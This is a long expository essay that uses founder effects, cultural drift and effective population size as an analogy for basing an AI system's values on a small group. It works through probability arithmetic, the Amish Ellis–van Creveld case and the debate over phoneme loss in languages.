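# Founder effects and population size in cultural evolution as an analogy for basing AI values on a small group

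## Why compare the people who set an AI's values with a founding population?

When a few people leave a large population and found a new one, they carry only part of the original group's variation. The resulting difference between the two populations is called a founder effect. Chance may remove more variation later, and some researchers argue that small, isolated populations also lose skills that are hard to learn. Geneticists worked out founder effects for inherited traits, and researchers who study customs, tools and beliefs as products of cultural evolution apply similar reasoning to what people learn from one another.

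Somebody has to decide whose values an advanced AI system should serve. If they choose the values of a small group, that group may relate to the system's later values roughly as founders relate to their descendants.

The *value base* of an AI system is the set of people whose values are the starting point for what the system is to serve, and it is narrow when it contains few people. The entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term "extrapolation base" and discusses several candidates: all living humans, all humans who have ever lived, all mammals, or only the people who contributed to the AI project. The entry favours all living humans, partly because that boundary is simple enough for people to agree on in advance.

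*Extrapolation* means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can say that Fred, in a sense, wants box B. Arbital lists three ways to extrapolate a person's wishes: imagine that they knew more facts, had considered more arguments, or understood themselves better and had some more self-control.

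*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI do what people's extrapolated wishes would agree on. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. It should not intervene in choices people would still disagree about, such as pizza toppings. Yudkowsky allowed that the strength and clarity of a preference could matter as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference in 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one in 60%.

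If an AI's values come from a small group, the quirks of a few people may shape everything that follows. In a stock example, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and instruct it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Later generations would have had to live with the result. Yudkowsky held that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but conceded that their choice of starting point greatly affects humanity whatever they intend. Programmers who hand the decision to all of humanity still choose how to consult it.

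Small groups already write down values for AI systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The credits name Amanda Askell as the author of most of the text and list four other main contributors, alongside many colleagues and several Claude models. Having five main contributors does not necessarily mean that the values are based on only five people, because a writer can try to set down values that millions share, or instruct a system to defer to people quite unlike the writer. Whether such an attempt succeeds is a separate question from how many people wrote the text.

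### How culture passes from person to person

*Cultural transmission* is the passing of information between individuals through social learning, such as watching and imitating, teaching, talking or reading. The information can be anything from how to make a pot to a belief about right and wrong. Mesoudi's *Cultural Evolution* (2024) counts beliefs, attitudes and norms as culture, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) includes values and desires. The theory is therefore meant to cover values, though much of its early fieldwork studied other things. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the first field studies to measure transmission, among Aka foragers in central Africa in 1986, looked at practical skills because people could often say who had taught them.

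Culture broadly resembles genetic inheritance. Individuals vary, learners inherit some of that variation, and some variants spread better than others. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* illustrates this with the past tense of "chide". Some English speakers said "chid" and others "chided", and children and newcomers copied what they heard. If the regular form, "chided", is easier to remember, it gains ground, as it has in print over the past two centuries. Variants can also become common or rare by chance, and migrants can bring in new ones. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of this process in 1973, borrowing heavily from population genetics.

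The differences between genetic and cultural inheritance matter as much for the comparison with AI. A child gets genes from two parents but can learn culture from any number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives the example of religious belief, which may come from one charismatic preacher, from both parents, or from a whole community of believers. Researchers distinguish learning from parents (vertical), from other adults of the parents' generation (oblique) and from peers (horizontal). Traditions learned from peers can change fast, while those learned from parents can be very stable, as *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* notes.

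Genes and culture also differ in when people acquire them. People get all their genes at conception, but they go on learning for life and can drop a practice and take it up again. *Demographic estimates from the Palaeolithic–Mesolithic boundary in Scandinavia* calls this perhaps the most striking difference. People also change their culture on purpose. They look for solutions to particular problems, imitate those they admire, follow the majority, and decide what is worth passing on.

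Cultural transmission also involves *copying error*, the difference between what a person does or believes and what someone copying them learns. Someone who eats a slice of sponge cake and tries to bake the same cake at home will probably end up with a different recipe. Genes are copied far more accurately. Copying error can destroy practices, but it can also create new ones.

These features can both help and hurt a small founding group. A gene variant that no founder carries can return only by mutation or migration, whereas people can recover a missing custom by reading about it, reasoning their way to it, or reinventing it because they need it. Inaccurate copying by individuals also doesn't always make the group lose a custom or view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1998 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which learners are bad at inferring what others think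 but tend to adopt the most common view. This tendency offsets much of the error, so the majority view tends to persist. The same tendency would presumably work against a view that only a few founders held.

### What corresponds to what

Applying a conclusion about founding populations to AI requires specifying what corresponds to the founders, their descendants, and so on. The pairings below are the natural ones, but none is exact.

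| Founding population | AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The people in the value base, who may be the designers themselves | Designers can choose to draw on people unlike themselves |
| Source population | Humanity | Designers still live among the source population and can consult it |
| Generations of learners | Successive models, or successive steps of reflection in an extrapolation | Reflection changes a person's own mind; nobody new has to learn anything |
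| Migration | Outside input, such as reviewers' comments, new facts and new arguments | Designers decide how much of it to let in |

The row on generations covers two different processes. When a company trains one model after another, something may pass from each model to the next and change along the way. *Claude's Constitution* is a small example, since earlier Claude models contributed to it and it shapes the behaviour of later ones. The other process, extrapolation, is prediction. If an AI tries to work out what Fred would think after ten years of study, any error is a misprediction, because nothing is being copied from Fred to a successor. Yudkowsky did want the prediction to include people's influence on one another ("had grown up farther together"), but this kind of cultural transmission happens only within the forecast. Evidence about copying error among toolmakers might therefore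 be relevant to successive models and have little to do with extrapolation.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry that a narrow value base "loses" something can mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse because each leaves less content than the source population had.

A founder effect can mean that content is missing from the start. A small group does not hold every value that humanity holds, so some values are absent before any are passed on. Testing this requires only a comparison of the founders with the population they came from, not any later history. For an AI system, the test would compare the values in the value base with the values of everybody else.

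Chance can also change what remains. This is called *drift*, a change in how common variants are that comes from luck in who copies whom rather than from any advantage. Billiard and Alvergne (2017) explain in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* that in the standard model, each new member of a population draws cultural parents at random. By chance, no one may copy a rare variant, and this is more likely in a smaller population. A single snapshot cannot establish drift. That takes either a record over time or a pattern of variation that chance alone would predict, along with some reason to think people were not dropping the variant because they disliked it.

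It can also mean that difficult content decays because copying is imperfect. Learners usually fall short of a skilled model, so hard skills are lost more readily than easy ones. Henrich's account of why smaller populations might lose complex technology rests on this mechanism. Evidence for it has to show that the content is hard to acquire and that learners err in a consistent direction. According to *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, most models of this kind deal with technology, where greater complexity brings greater returns. Folk tales and matters of style may behave differently. Applying the argument to values first requires an account of what makes a value complex or hard to learn, which evidence about tools such as fish-hooks will not provide.

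A small population may lack a tool because its founders arrived without it, or because people later lost it through bad luck or bad copying. They may also never have invented it, since fewer people produce fewer inventions. The tool's absence alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

Yudkowsky separates two of the claims in a thought experiment, which he used to argue against programmers who want to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He supposes, as a simplification, that human motivation is a sum of 245 components, U₁ to U₂₄₅, and that the programmers manage to transfer rough versions of the first ten, V₁ to V₁₀. Wherever V₁ differs from U₁, the AI departs from human wishes because of copying error. But even a flawless transfer would leave out the other 235 components, and the AI would ignore them. It might, for example, take away people's liberty to protect them from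 harm.

The two faults need different repairs, because better copying doesn't help with U₁₁ and a longer list doesn't make V₁ more accurate. Similarly, adding people to a value base may fill gaps in it without making later transmission more faithful. Yudkowsky also allowed for chance, remarking that a bird chirping at the programmers' window could alter the outcome. That is sensitivity to small causes rather than drift in the sense above, which requires a population of variants and luck in the copying.

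### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy uses known similarities between two things to infer another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar thing the source and the other the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they too might have inhabitants. Adding more similarities of this kind does little to support his conclusion unless someone can explain how they relate to life.

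The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore asked for a causal connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. She also asked that nothing essential to that connection be known to fail in the target. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. Paul Bartha's more recent test also requires a clear link in the source and no critical difference in the target, but the link can be of whatever kind suits the subject. This is reasonable, since good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. Hesse's stricter demand seems right for founders and AI designers, because missing content, drift and decay are each claims about what causes a loss, so the same causal mechanism has to operate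 in both cases.

Cultural evolution, the source of this analogy, is already partly an analogy itself. The idea of cultural drift comes from genetics, and Billiard and Alvergne argue that researchers should build models of chance for cultural data instead of reusing the geneticists' models. Harsher critics, including the biologist Richard Lewontin, deny that culture has any real counterpart to reproduction and natural selection. A conclusion drawn from genes and applied to customs, then to AI, has to hold at both steps.

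The comparison may hold for one claim and fail for another. The claim about missing content requires only that a small group holds less than the larger group around it, which is as true of engineers as of islanders, though engineers can write down values they do not share. Drift requires chance in what gets copied, and developers who select training material deliberately may leave less room for chance than a village does. Decay requires learners who consistently fall short of the people they learn from. An AI system that learns from a written text differs from an apprentice watching a boatbuilder, because its makers can check the text and reuse it word for word.

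## What is missing when a few people found a population?

Small populations often vary less than large ones. One explanation is that they lose gene variants by chance over the generations. In *Systematics and the Origin of Species* (1942), the biologist Ernst Mayr suggested another explanation, that a single pair or a single fertilised female may have started the population, carrying "only a very small proportion of the variability of the parent population". Mayr called this the "founder" principle and thought it could also explain why some large populations are uniform, particularly isolated ones near the edge of a species' range.

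Mayr's example was the reef heron. Over most of its range, 10 to 30% of the birds are white and the rest are grey. Suppose two herons, picked at random, colonise an island. The probability that neither is white is 81% if white birds are 10% of the source population and 49% if they are 30%. If neither is white and neither carries a hidden gene for white, the island's herons may all be grey until new birds arrive, even if white feathers were never a disadvantage.

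A bottleneck differs slightly from a founding, in which a small group leaves and the source population carries on elsewhere. In a bottleneck, an existing population shrinks sharply for a time, and its survivors become the founders of the later population. Geneticists often use "founder effect" for both, as *Founder Effects in Hereditary Hemorrhagic Telangiectasia* does, and the arithmetic of sampling is the same. But the variants missing after a founding still exist in the source population, so a migrant could bring them back, while those lost in a bottleneck may no longer exist anywhere.

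After the founding, a population can lose more variants through drift, which is random change from one generation to the next. *A centenary tale* separates the two losses in simulations of fire-bellied toads, which people introduced to Beijing about a century ago. The simulated source population had an average of 17.3 variants at each gene location studied. That number fell fast at the founding, then kept falling through drift until it levelled off after 20 to 40 years as the population grew. Simulations with more founders or faster growth ended with more variants.

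In 1954, Mayr went further and argued that, because genes interact, the founding of a population could set off a "genetic revolution" and send it in a new evolutionary direction. That theory is still controversial, although the biologist Alan Templeton defends it in *Founder Events and Speciation*. The simpler claim about missing variants doesn't depend on Mayr's theory.

### A rare disorder among the Amish

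The best-known human cases come from groups whose religion or language keeps them apart. The Old Order Amish of North America descend from a small, identifiable set of founders, marry mostly among themselves and keep extensive family records. They also have an unusually high rate of Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a disorder that causes short stature, extra fingers and, in about 60% of cases, heart defects (Baujat and Le Merrer, 2007, *Ellis-Van Creveld syndrome*). It is recessive, so a child has it only if they inherit a faulty gene copy from both parents.

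The case report *Ellis-Van Creveld Syndrome* gives the syndrome's rate among the Amish of Pennsylvania as one in 5,000 live births, nearly thirty times the rate of seven in a million among other people. According to *Ellis–van Creveld Syndrome in Iran, a Case Report and Review*, Victor McKusick and colleagues described 52 Amish cases in 1964, and 30 of those children died in their first year. The true rate was probably higher than one in 5,000, because 52 cases at that rate would require about 260,000 births, which seems far too many for so small a community.

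The founding alone could explain part or all of a rate of one in 5,000, or 200 in a million, depending on the number of founders. If people choose partners at random, a rate of seven in a million means that about one person in 190 carries a single faulty copy. If one of 100 founders is a carrier, the new population starts with about twice the usual share of carriers, and if it too mates at random, about 25 births in a million will have the disorder. Later drift or marriages between relatives would have to account for the rest. With only 35 founders, one carrier would be enough to produce a rate of one in 5,000 without either. So we can't tell from a high rate today how much happened at the founding unless we also know the number of founders and how they and their descendants married.

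### The arithmetic of absence

Suppose that a share *p* of a large source population has some variant, which could be a gene, a custom or an opinion. A founder picked at random lacks it with probability 1 − *p*. If chance picks *n* founders independently, the probability that all of them lack it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of people have a variant, the chance that no founder has it is about 60% with ten founders, 8% with 50 and 0.6% with 100. (For genes, where everyone has two copies, *p* is the share of gene copies and the exponent is 2*n*.) For a 95% chance of including a variant, a group needs about 3/*p* founders: 60 for a variant at 5%, 300 for one at 1%, and 3,000 for one at 0.1%.

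Founding affects average diversity very differently. Geneticists usually measure this diversity as the probability, *H*, that two random draws from a population are different variants. Two random draws with replacement from *n* founders, each carrying one copy, pick the same founder with probability 1/*n*, in which case the variants are the same. Otherwise they pick two separate founders, who differ with probability *H*, just as two members of the source population would. The expected diversity among the founders is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)*H*, so on average ten founders keep 90% of the source population's diversity.

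| | 10 founders | 50 founders | 100 founders | 1,000 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a 5% variant is missing | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| Chance that a 1% variant is missing | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Chance that a 0.1% variant is missing | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| Average diversity kept | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

Rare variants can vanish with so little effect on *H* because they contribute little to it. Suppose half of a population holds one view and ten minority views are held by 5% each. Its diversity is 0.725. Ten founders chosen at random will have an expected diversity of about 0.65, which is only modestly lower, but on average six of the ten minority views will have disappeared.

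Sampling can also make a rare view common. If one person in 1,000 holds a view and one of ten founders happens to hold it, the view starts out in the new population at 10%, a hundred times its former share. The chance of this is about 1% for any particular view. On average, a view's share doesn't change, because the many foundings in which it disappears balance the few in which it jumps. But large populations contain many rare views. If there are 1,000 of them, each held by one person in 1,000, ten founders will bring about ten on average. At least one rare view will therefore almost certainly become common, but nobody can predict which.

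Many traits, such as how much risk people will accept, vary by degree, and for these the founders' average matters. If a trait has a standard deviation of σ in the source population, the average of *n* random founders typically differs from the source average by about σ/√*n*, and is as likely to be too high as too low. That difference is 0.32σ for ten founders and 0.1σ for 100. Halving it takes four times as many founders. Across many such traits, a founding group will be close to the source average on most and far from it on a few.

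### An illustration with moral views

In this invented example, 5% of people in a society think it is seriously wrong to kill insects for convenience, and one in 1,000 thinks lying is wrong even to save a life. When people rate, from 0 to 100, how much weight the interests of future generations deserve, their ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 20.

Suppose ten people chosen at random leave to found a colony. There is a 60% chance that none of them objects to killing insects. There is a 1% chance that at least one of them rejects all lying, and if so, at least a tenth of the colony holds a view that is almost unheard of at home. There is roughly a one in three chance that their average answer about future generations is more than six points from 50. With 100 colonists, the chance that nobody objects to killing insects falls to 0.6%. The chance that at least one colonist rejects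 all lying rises to just under 10%, but one such person would be only 1% of the colony. There is still roughly a one in three chance that the average answer about future generations is more than two points from 50.

The same figures would apply to an AI system whose values were based on ten or 100 people picked at random, if it drew only on the moral views those people hold. The figures would overstate the loss if the system also drew on what those people know, since people can describe moral views that they reject.

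### Do languages lose sounds when people found new groups?

The most ambitious attempt to find a founder effect in culture concerns phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, like the *b* and *p* in "bin" and "pin". Human genetic diversity falls with distance from Africa. According to *Language: Its Origin and Ongoing Evolution*, a consensus is forming that a serial founder effect did much to cause this. Small groups repeatedly split off to settle new land, and each split lost some diversity. Atkinson (2011), in *Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model of Language Expansion*, proposed that languages had lost phonemes along the same route.

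Atkinson took 504 languages from a standard database and compared the size of their sound inventories with their distance from 2,560 possible starting points around the world. The best-fitting starting points were in central and southern Africa. Distance from there accounted for 30% of the variation in inventory size, or 19% after allowing for the number of speakers, since languages with fewer speakers also tended to have smaller inventories. For genetic markers that natural selection does not affect, distance accounts for 80 to 85% of the variation. Atkinson found the same pattern when comparing averages for language families and when leaving out regions settled since the last ice age.

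Even if the pattern is real, it isn't a founder effect of the kind that Mayr described. Ten emigrants carry only some of their population's genes, but they bring all of its phonemes, because each of them speaks the whole language. Pérez-Losada and Fort (2018) make this point in *A serial founder effect model of phonemic diversity based on phonemic loss*, although they defend Atkinson's proposal. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives a zero chance of losing a phoneme at the split, because *p* is 100%. Any loss has to come later, through miscopying or some other process in small or sparse populations.

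In *Comment on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"*, Cysouw, Dediu and Moran (2012) objected that Atkinson's database sorted languages into coarse classes, such as small, average or large vowel inventories, and that his method gave vowels and tones as much weight as the far more numerous consonants. His measure correlated only imperfectly (*r* = 0.60) with actual phoneme counts. Using those counts and the same search method, they found two best-fitting origins, one in eastern Africa and one in the Caucasus. When they applied the method to other features of language, they found "origins" all over the world.

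Atkinson replied in *Response to Comments on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"* that the critics' own reweighted data still favoured an African origin once they allowed for population size and relatedness. He saw no reason to expect every feature of language to show a founder effect. This is fair, but it does not resolve a problem with the supposed cause. Everyone alive during the spread from Africa lived in small communities, so the link between few speakers and few phonemes should appear among small languages. Cysouw and colleagues found almost no such link (*r* = 0.04), and the correlation became significant only when they included languages with more than 100,000 speakers. Atkinson answered that colonisation had distorted the sizes of small groups and that there were too few data points to detect a trend.

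Larger samples did not strengthen the case for a link between population size and the number of sounds in a language. Moran, McCloy and Wright (2012), in *Revisiting population size vs phoneme inventory size*, studied 969 languages and found little sign that population size matters after accounting for which languages are related. Donohue and Nichols (2011), in *Does phoneme inventory size correlate with population size?*, reached a similar conclusion with 1,350. They call a correlation of 0.27 insignificant, which is puzzling because it would normally be highly significant in a sample that large. Their closer comparisons are more persuasive. They found no consistent link within regions or language families, and almost no trend among groups of up to 5,000 people. They also describe Kayardild, the language of an Australian island community that probably never had more than a few hundred speakers.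 It has an ordinary set of Australian sounds despite centuries or more of isolation and at least one collapse in numbers.

Hunley, Bowern and Healy, in *Rejection of a serial founder effects model of genetic and linguistic coevolution*, tested whether repeated founding had shaped both genes and phonemes. Repeated founding should produce particular patterns of variation within and between groups, as well as a decline in variation with distance. Genetic data from 100 populations fitted every prediction, but phoneme data from 725 languages contradicted most of them. Phonemes seemed to change too fast to preserve traces of such old events.

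In 2015 Nicole Creanza and colleagues compared the phonemes of 2,082 languages with genetic data from 246 populations, and they too found that inventory sizes did not follow the predicted pattern. The best-fitting origin in their analysis was northern Europe. Pérez-Losada and Fort reply that this region just happens to be about equally far from Oceania and South America, where inventories are smallest. A second result is harder to reconcile with a founder effect. The inventories of isolated languages varied more in size than those of languages with many neighbours, rather than simply being smaller. Isolation seems to let a language change more independently, so it may gain sounds as well as lose them.

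*An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity* (Graff, Ringen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in the structures of language more generally, including grammar. In isolated regions, people are genetically less diverse but their languages differ more from one another. This doesn't refute founder effects, because the genetic measure concerns individuals while the linguistic one compares whole languages, and repeated founding also makes populations genetically more different from each other. It does mean that small, separate groups can differ a lot from each other even if each has little variety within it.

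The worldwide decline in phonemes with distance from Africa is weak evidence of loss, because simulations can reproduce it from nearly opposite assumptions. In *Can a linguistic serial founder effect originating in Africa explain the worldwide phonemic cline?*, Fort and Pérez-Losada (2016) reproduced the decline by assuming that languages began with few phonemes and that only dense populations added more. Pérez-Losada and Fort (2018) reproduced it by assuming that languages began with many phonemes and that sparse populations lost them.

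Guzmán Naranjo, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Why modelling space is hard*, using 36 Polynesian languages because archaeologists know roughly the order in which Polynesians settled the Pacific. Phoneme inventories shrank slightly with distance from Samoa, but the estimate was too uncertain to be strong evidence of a trend. Allowing for the influence of neighbouring non-Polynesian languages cut the model's typical prediction error from about 3.7 phonemes to 2.2, while allowing for distance along the settlement route barely reduced it. The Polynesian expansion may be too recent to show a slow effect. Still, the obvious interpretation is that eastern Polynesians had few neighbours to borrow sounds from, which would explain their smaller inventories without any loss of sounds at the founding.

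So Atkinson's study isn't good evidence of a cultural founder effect. But its failure doesn't count against founder effects for opinions, skills or customs that only some members of a population have. Unlike phonemes, these can be missing from a small group of emigrants.

### Founders are rarely a random sample

The arithmetic above assumes that founders are drawn independently and at random from the whole source population. Real founders often come as families and friends. If ten colonists are five couples, and each couple agrees about everything, they amount to five independent draws. The chance that none of them holds a view shared by 5% of the source population then rises from 60% to 77%.

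Founders may also contribute very unequally. *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater* describes sea-run stickleback fish that colonised three lakes. In each lake a few "jackpot" fish supplied most of the gene variants suited to fresh water, because most of the other founders did poorly there. Far fewer fish shaped the later population than arrived, and which ones did depended on selection as well as luck.

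The most serious problem is that founders may differ systematically from the people they leave. The web essay *The Real Founder Effect* suggests that the first animals to cross a barrier probably have exceptional strength and stamina. Human settlers may leave because of their convictions. Suppose 5% of a society holds some view, but only 0.5% of the circle the founders come from does. A hundred founders drawn at random from the whole society would have a 0.6% chance of including nobody who holds it, compared with 61% for a hundred drawn at random from the circle. If the circle's average on some trait differs from society's by half a standard deviation, recruiting 1,000 founders from it instead of ten reduces the random error but not that difference.

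Selection can also increase breadth. Ten people chosen because each holds a different minority view will preserve all ten views, which a random sample of ten would almost never do, but each view will be far more common in the group than it was in the population. Someone choosing the people whose values an AI will be based on could select them this way. If an AI company used its own staff instead, it would already have selected them through hiring, and a larger staff would not correct for that selection.

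Whether a sample is random also depends on the trait. The founders of an Amish community presumably didn't know which of them carried the gene for Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, so it is reasonable to treat that as luck, but their religion was not a matter of chance.

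## How does chance change what a small group passes on?

After its founding, a small group can keep losing variation through drift, the luck of who copies whom, even if nobody objects to what disappears. Geneticists usually study drift with the Wright–Fisher model, which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman adapted to culture in 1981, as Billiard and Alvergne recount.

In the simplest model of cultural drift, a population always has *N* members, and each holds one variant of a trait, such as a view about whether lying is ever right. *N* newcomers then replace them all. Each newcomer picks one member of the old generation at random and copies that person's variant perfectly. Several newcomers may copy the same person, and some people may not be copied at all.

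Suppose five of ten people think lying is sometimes right and five think it never is. Each of ten newcomers has an even chance of learning either view, but the chance that they split five to five again is only about 25%. If they split six to four, the next generation learns from that uneven group, and nothing pulls it back towards an even split. Eventually all ten people will hold the same view. This is called *fixation*, and in this simple model it is permanent because no one is left to teach the other view.

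A view with only one holder disappears at once if every newcomer picks somebody else. In a population of *N*, the probability of this is (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which is 35% for ten people and 37% for 1,000, so a larger population doesn't protect a lone dissenter's view. It does protect a view that 10% of people hold, because 100 people in a population of 1,000 would hold it, and the chance that no newcomer picks any of them is practically zero.

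### How fast does variety disappear?

Each generation works like a new founding, with the newcomers as founders, so the earlier arithmetic applies again. Expected diversity (*H*, the chance that two random draws differ) shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* every generation. After *t* generations it is

*H*ₜ = (1 − 1/*N*)ᵗ *H*₀.

| | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity left after 1 generation | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
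| Diversity left after 20 generations | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Diversity left after 100 generations | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| Generations to lose half the diversity | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| Rough average wait until one of two equally common views takes over | 14 generations | 140 generations | 1,400 generations |

A group founded by ten people loses on average only a tenth of the original diversity, but a group that stays at ten people for 20 generations loses nearly nine tenths. How long a group stays small can therefore matter more than its starting size.

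Luck determines which variant wins. If a variant is *neutral*, meaning that learners neither favour nor avoid it, its chance of eventually reaching fixation equals its starting share. This is because drift doesn't change a variant's expected share. If the variant starts at 10%, its expected share in the distant future is still 10%. By then its actual share must be either 0% or 100%, so its chance of reaching 100% must be 10%.

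*The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* (Fogarty and Kandler, 2020) uses a slightly different model, in which one newcomer at a time replaces someone who dies. Its formula gives the same odds when neither variant has an advantage. It also implies that a neutral variant with a single holder lasts, on average, about 2.8 generations among ten people and 7.5 among 1,000. These averages are short because most new variants disappear almost immediately. In the Wright–Fisher model, the few that take over need roughly 2*N* generations, or about 20 in a group of ten and 2,000 in a group of 1,000.

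In the earlier example, one person in 1,000 holds a view. The chance that one of ten random founders holds it is about 1%. If one does, the view starts at 10% in the colony and has a 10% chance of taking over. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.1%, which is the view's share in the source population and also its chance of eventually taking over there. Founding a colony doesn't improve a rare view's long-run odds, but it brings the result much sooner.

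### What if people keep inventing new variants?

In reality, people also come up with new ideas. Suppose that each newcomer, with probability *μ*, invents a completely new variant instead of copying. Loss and invention then reach a balance in which two random people hold different variants with a probability of about

2*Nμ* / (1 + 2*Nμ*).

Suppose each newcomer copies a randomly chosen member of the population, except for one in 100 who invents a new variant. In the long run, the chance that two randomly chosen people have different variants is about 17% in a population of ten, 67% in a population of 100 and 95% in a population of 1,000. A larger population is more varied because more people invent variants and because it loses them more slowly.

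The balance concerns only the amount of variety. Old variants keep disappearing as new ones replace them, so a group may eventually have as many views as its founders had, but none of the same ones. That might satisfy someone who cares about diversity, but not someone who wanted to preserve the founders' values.

The Wright–Fisher model also assumes that a person can hold only one variant at a time. This suits a question like whether lying is ever right, but people can learn a new song or take up a new moral concern without dropping an old one. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) models traits that accumulate like this. In the model, newborns know nothing. They learn from random people, each time picking up everything the other person knows, and they keep it until they die. Occasionally someone invents a new trait.

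If people learn from others less than once in an average lifetime, the number of traits stays small. If they learn somewhat more often, traits build up for many generations and then suddenly collapse to almost none, even though the population stays the same size. In the main example, 100 people learn from someone about 1.3 times per lifetime. At a typical moment, about 23 of them know nearly all the old traits, and most of the rest know almost none. The traits collapse when the knowledgeable people happen to die faster than they pass on what they know.

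The average time between collapses in this example is about 85 generations. It grows exponentially with population size, reaching about 1,400 generations with 200 people. A sudden loss of culture therefore doesn't prove that the population shrank. Wakano and colleagues also warn that data from a single moment may be misleading, since the number of traits depends partly on how long ago the last collapse happened. They admit that their assumption of all-or-nothing learning is unrealistic. When they let learners miss some traits, the number of traits stayed lower and followed the length of the group's unbroken chain of learning less closely.

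### Do people really copy at random?

In the 1990s, the archaeologist Fraser Neiman compared the variety of decoration on pottery from southern Illinois, made between 200 BC and AD 600, with what random copying and innovation would produce. He concluded that drift explained most of it. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) reached a similar conclusion about first names, prehistoric pottery and the technologies cited in patent applications. In all three cases a few variants were very common and most were rare, as a simple model of random copying predicts. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that the model also fitted 50 years of changes in the popularity of dog breeds in America, apart from some large swings in particular breeds.

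These results can hold even when people choose carefully. Parents may think hard about a child's name, but if their reasons differ enough and don't favour the same names, the totals can look like the result of chance. The same could be true of moral views.

But other kinds of copying can leave the same pattern, and some of the evidence for drift has failed later tests. Billiard and Alvergne describe the example of the pottery that Bentley and colleagues used, from western Germany about 7,000 years ago. Shennan and Wilkinson had applied different statistics to the same sample and found signs that potters came to prefer rare designs. Neither analysis tested whether the departures from random copying were statistically significant. Kandler and Shennan (2013) developed a test that tracked how often designs appeared over time, and it rejected random copying.

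The faster a name or dog breed becomes popular, the faster people abandon it. Drift doesn't predict this, because under random copying a variant's future depends only on its present share, not on how fast it rose. Researchers have suggested that people are wary of fads, or that they respond to past as well as present popularity.

A mismatch with the model can thus rule out purely random copying, but a match doesn't prove that copying was random, especially if the only evidence is how common each variant was at a single point in time. A mismatch also doesn't always mean people preferred some variants. In simulations for *Cultural linkage*, people copied at random but learned some traits together as a package. The packages reduced the typical difference between people. An archaeologist who didn't know about the packages could mistake this effect for a preference. The range of outcomes still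 overlapped by 61% with the range from the standard Wright–Fisher model, so in many cases an archaeologist couldn't have used the data to tell the two apart.

### Why a head count can mislead

Real populations grow and shrink, and some people influence many more learners than others. Researchers therefore use the *effective population size*, the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. The human effective population size for genes is only about 10,000, possibly because of past bottlenecks. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) worked out how to apply the idea to culture.

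They compare a population that has always had 500 members with one that has 1,000 now but fell to ten people for one generation, ten generations ago. The larger population has an effective size of only about 92. The calculation uses the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to small numbers:

10 / (1/10 + 9/1,000) ≈ 92.

Over those ten generations, the population that shrank loses about 11% of its diversity, nearly all of it in the single bottleneck generation, while the steady population loses 2%. The effective size also depends on the period over which it is averaged, and would be about 500 instead of 92 over 100 generations with one such bottleneck.

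Unequal influence has a similar effect. If the population's size is constant, its effective size is

*N*ₑ = (*N* − 1) / *σ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance in how many learners copy each person. If 1,000 people all learn from the same ten role models in each generation, the effective size is ten. If they all learn from one person, it is one. A large community that takes its moral views from a few preachers may therefore lose views as fast as a tiny one. The same community could have a large effective size for cooking, which people learn from many different relatives. Henrich and some others use "effective population size" for the number of people who share information, but Deffner and colleagues point out that this leaves out how evenly influence is spread.

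Their simulations of social networks, each with 1,000 people, show that extra connections don't necessarily slow drift. When links between people are random, the effective size equals the number of people, regardless of how many links there are. Networks with a few very well-connected people have a smaller effective size and less diversity. In "small-world" networks, where people learn mostly from close neighbours and only a few links reach further, the effective size can exceed the number of people, because influence is more even and a rare variant can survive in one part of the network. Adding links to such a network can speed up drift.

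When two simulated populations swapped members, neither population's effective size changed, because newcomers still copied random people. But even a little migration raised diversity, and more migration added little. Deffner and colleagues also let outsiders serve as extra role models without moving in. This made two learners less likely to copy the same person but didn't reduce the random swings in how common each variant was, so effective size rose by one standard definition and stayed the same by another. Here too, the first small amounts of contact added the most diversity.

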